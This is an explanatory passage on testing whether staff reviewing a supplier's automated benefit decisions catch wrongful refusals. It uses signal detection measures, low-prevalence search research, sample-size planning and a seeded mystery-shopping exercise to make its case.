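Before the course, the supplier gives a group of handlers 200 decisions, 20 of them wrong. The handlers only have to mark the decisions they doubt, much as Stringham and colleagues asked people to predict an AI's failures instead of answering the questions themselves. After the course, the group judges another 200 decisions of similar difficulty, again with 20 wrong.

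| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions flagged | 9 of 180 (5%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |

The handlers also flagged four times as many correct decisions, so the improvement in the first row doesn't by itself show that the training worked. Overall accuracy doesn't show it either, because someone who accepted all 200 decisions would score 90%.

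Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones from the willingness to flag. Imagine that each file gives the handler a feeling, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Wrong decisions produce a stronger feeling on average, but the two kinds overlap. The handler flags a decision when the feeling passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

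d′ = z(share of wrong decisions flagged) − z(share of correct decisions flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. A d′ of 0 means staff flag wrong and correct decisions equally often.

- Before: d′ = −0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.39
- After: d′ = 0.524 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.37

The cut-off, called the criterion, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It fell from 0.95 to 0.16, so the handlers needed much less evidence before flagging a decision. There was no sign that they had become better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones.

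The cost of this is easy to miss in a test where one decision in ten is wrong. Suppose staff checked all 20,000 of the supplier's monthly decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and flagged them at the same rates:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 40 | 70 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 995 | 3,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3.9% | 1.7% |

After the course, staff would catch 30 more errors but raise 2,985 more false alarms, or about 100 for each extra error caught. If each false alarm takes £5 of staff time, the supplier would spend about £500 to find each missing £150 discount. That could still be worthwhile if the error had cut off someone's heating, or if one report would expose a fault affecting hundreds of people. But the supplier could probably have got the same result without a course, by telling staff to flag more decisions.

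The figures look better for handlers who see only disputed decisions, about one in nine of which is wrong. The share of their flags that are correct would fall from 50% to 30%. The supplier should therefore do this calculation using the error rate among the decisions each group of staff sees.

Peh and colleagues want every test of this kind to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone, because a test that scores only the catches "rewards suspicion". Candidates must do both to pass their test. They also count it as a false alarm if a candidate holds or cancels something when no written rule has been broken. The candidate should instead raise the matter with whoever has the right to decide.

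Their evidence for the test itself comes from simulated candidates, and they work for the institute that is developing it as a commercial product, but their argument doesn't depend on that data. They also give a useful correction for small numbers. A handler who catches both errors in a test that has only two has a rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. Adding half to the number caught and one to the total number of errors gives 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83%.

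Studies of real training have found this kind of excess suspicion. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, which compared ways of teaching people to spot fraudulent emails, participants wrongly flagged genuine ones. One thought a message from the mayor's office was a trick because it appealed to authority. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites studies in which training against misinformation may have made people more likely to call any statement false.

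Training can avoid this effect. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested a 30-minute course on 32 US government analysts. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. The course warned against relying too much on any single clue. Kamali and colleagues contrast it with an earlier course that made people almost 20 points better at spotting artificial faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones.

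The supplier could use *EduPanel* (2026) as a guide to what score to expect. In that study, experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The handlers in the example scored slightly higher than that before the course, though scores from such different tasks are only roughly comparable.

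### The rare-target effect

A test in which 10% of the decisions are wrong may also overstate how many errors staff catch at work, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for things such as letters, weapons in luggage or signs of disease in scans. It compared searches in which about half the images contained a target with searches in which 1% to 30% did. In some of this research, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

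The main cause was a change in the criterion, which differed by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity hardly changed, so people could still tell a target from a harmless object about as well as before, but they needed more convincing. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which could mean that some disappointing results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

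No participants in these studies read benefit files, and few of the studies tested rates below 1%, so it is uncertain how far the effect applies to a 0.5% error rate in customer decisions. If it does, staff who catch 70% of errors in a test would catch fewer at work. They would probably also raise fewer false alarms, so the share of their flags that are correct could be higher than 1.7%. The seeded test is still a fair way to compare trained with untrained staff if both groups see the same proportion of errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how many errors the firm is missing.

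Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 people and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed targets that rarely appeared (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). A half-hour test in a quiet room may therefore not show how well staff notice errors late on a Friday afternoon.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. A training session in which four out of ten decisions are wrong, with feedback after each, resembles one of those bursts. This could explain a result like the supplier's, where staff flag more of everything after the course. A second test some weeks later would show whether this extra flagging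 has worn off and whether any improvement in spotting errors has lasted.

Airports routinely add fake targets to screeners' normal work. Many countries require a system that projects an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately shows that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to retrain.

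Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a simple version of this with students searching for letters on a screen. Extra targets, followed by feedback, helped them find more of the ordinary ones. But in an experiment with two target letters, extra targets of only one letter didn't help the students find the other. False alarms didn't rise, although they were so rare in this easy task that a small rise would have been hard to see.

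If the supplier seeded its live work with hundreds of wrongful refusals, staff would therefore probably get better at spotting them, and the test scores would no longer reflect how well they do in normal work. Seeding fewer cases and varying the errors would be better. Twenty seeded cases a month among 20,000 decisions would raise the error rate only from 0.5% to 0.6%. Over a year, the 240 seeded cases would be enough to estimate the share that staff catch to within about six percentage points. They would be too few to judge any one handler, but scoring individuals may be unwise anyway, because staff who fear a bad score have a reason to flag everything.

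### Comparison groups and sample size

The example suggests that the course failed, but is too small to prove that. With only 20 wrong decisions in each test, chance alone could shift the measured change in d′ by about 0.9 in either direction, which could easily hide a worthwhile improvement.

The cases used after training might also be easier than those used before it. Kamali and colleagues dealt with this by splitting their images into two sets. Half the analysts saw set A before the course and set B afterwards, and the other half saw them in the reverse order. Any firm can copy this at little expense. However, every analyst took the course, so some of the improvement could have come from having already practised the task.

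To rule that out, the supplier needs some handlers to take both tests without the course in between. It can stagger the training so that everyone still gets the course. A lottery picks half the handlers to train in March, and the rest train in May. Everyone takes a test in February and another in April, so the supplier can compare trained with untrained staff in April. A third test in July shows whether the first group's gains have lasted.

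The number of people needed depends on how big an improvement the supplier wants to be able to detect. Suppose a modest effect means that staff catch 53% of errors instead of 40%, with false alarms staying at 5%. That raises d′ by about 0.33. If each handler judges 60 decisions, 20 of them wrong, individual scores might have a standard deviation of about 0.66, partly because people differ and partly because the test is short. The improvement is then half a standard deviation. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, is:

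people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (improvement in standard deviations)² = 16 ÷ 0.5² = 64

That makes 128 people, but the supplier has only 100 handlers. Adjusting for February test scores reduces the number needed, because it accounts for some handlers being better to begin with. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls by a quarter (0.5²), to 48 in each group. That is 96 in total, which the supplier can just manage. To detect an effect half as large, it would need four times as many people.

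Trained handlers may tell untrained colleagues what they learned, which makes the course look less effective than it is. The supplier could avoid this by training whole teams at a time, but the test would then need more people because teammates tend to resemble each other. With teams of ten and a mild correlation of 0.05 between teammates, it would need 45% more.

A firm with 15 caseworkers can't run an experiment like this. It can still give everyone a seeded test and discuss the errors most of them missed, but a small change in the average score wouldn't prove that the course worked.

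### Testing the whole chain

The supplier can plant the same fault in several teams' files to see whether anyone connects the cases and whether the report reaches someone who can act. A seeded test on single files doesn't show either of these things.

For this exercise, the supplier creates ten test accounts for customers whose electricity meter was recently replaced. Each has been refused the winter discount because the software is still looking for the old meter's serial number. Over two weeks, people playing these customers ring different teams, and each mentions the new meter in passing. Five other callers have been correctly refused and are just as annoyed. The ten calls might go like this:

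| What the supplier measures | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Handlers who doubted the refusal | 7 of 10 |
| Handlers who logged it | 4 of those 7 |
| Notes that mentioned the new meter | 3 of 4 |
| Time from the first call until someone connected the cases | 9 days |
| Time from then until the owner decided whether to pause | 3 days |
| Handlers who received a reply | 1 of 4 |

These handlers are fairly good at spotting the error, so another course on spotting errors would not be the best use of money. The supplier would do better to find out why three people doubted the refusal but wrote nothing down, and why three of the four who did write got no answer.

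Making doubts easier to log can raise the chance of an alarm about as much as training handlers to spot errors. Suppose the supplier's alarm goes off at three notes, and handlers doubt 40% of errors and log half of those doubts. The chance of at least three notes from ten calls involving errors is then 32%. Training that raises the share of errors they doubt to 70% would increase that chance to 74%. Without the training, making reporting so easy that handlers log 90% of their doubts would increase it to 76%.

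The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test on a smaller scale, using "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that human reviewers have a meaningful say. It also tells organisations to write down their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rates, and to report the results to senior management. It is wise to set the pass mark before the exercise, because the people responsible for a poor result may judge it acceptable afterwards.

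Two or three people need to know about the exercise in advance, and one of them should be able to stop it at any time. They should step in as soon as the owner decides to pause the software, so that the pause doesn't affect real customers and engineers don't waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The 15 calls should avoid the busiest hours.

Staff should know that the supplier runs such exercises, but not when. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* reports that people who knew they were judging emails correctly identified about three in four of both the fraudulent and the genuine ones, and suggests that knowing about the task may have helped. The supplier should publish results for the whole organisation, not for individual handlers. Otherwise, staff may try to work out whether a customer is an actor instead of checking the customer's award letter.

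Each exercise tests the organisation once, so comparing two exercises can't show that training made the difference. If the supplier takes nine days to connect the cases this year and four days next year, the course may have helped, or Priya may have been on holiday during the first exercise.
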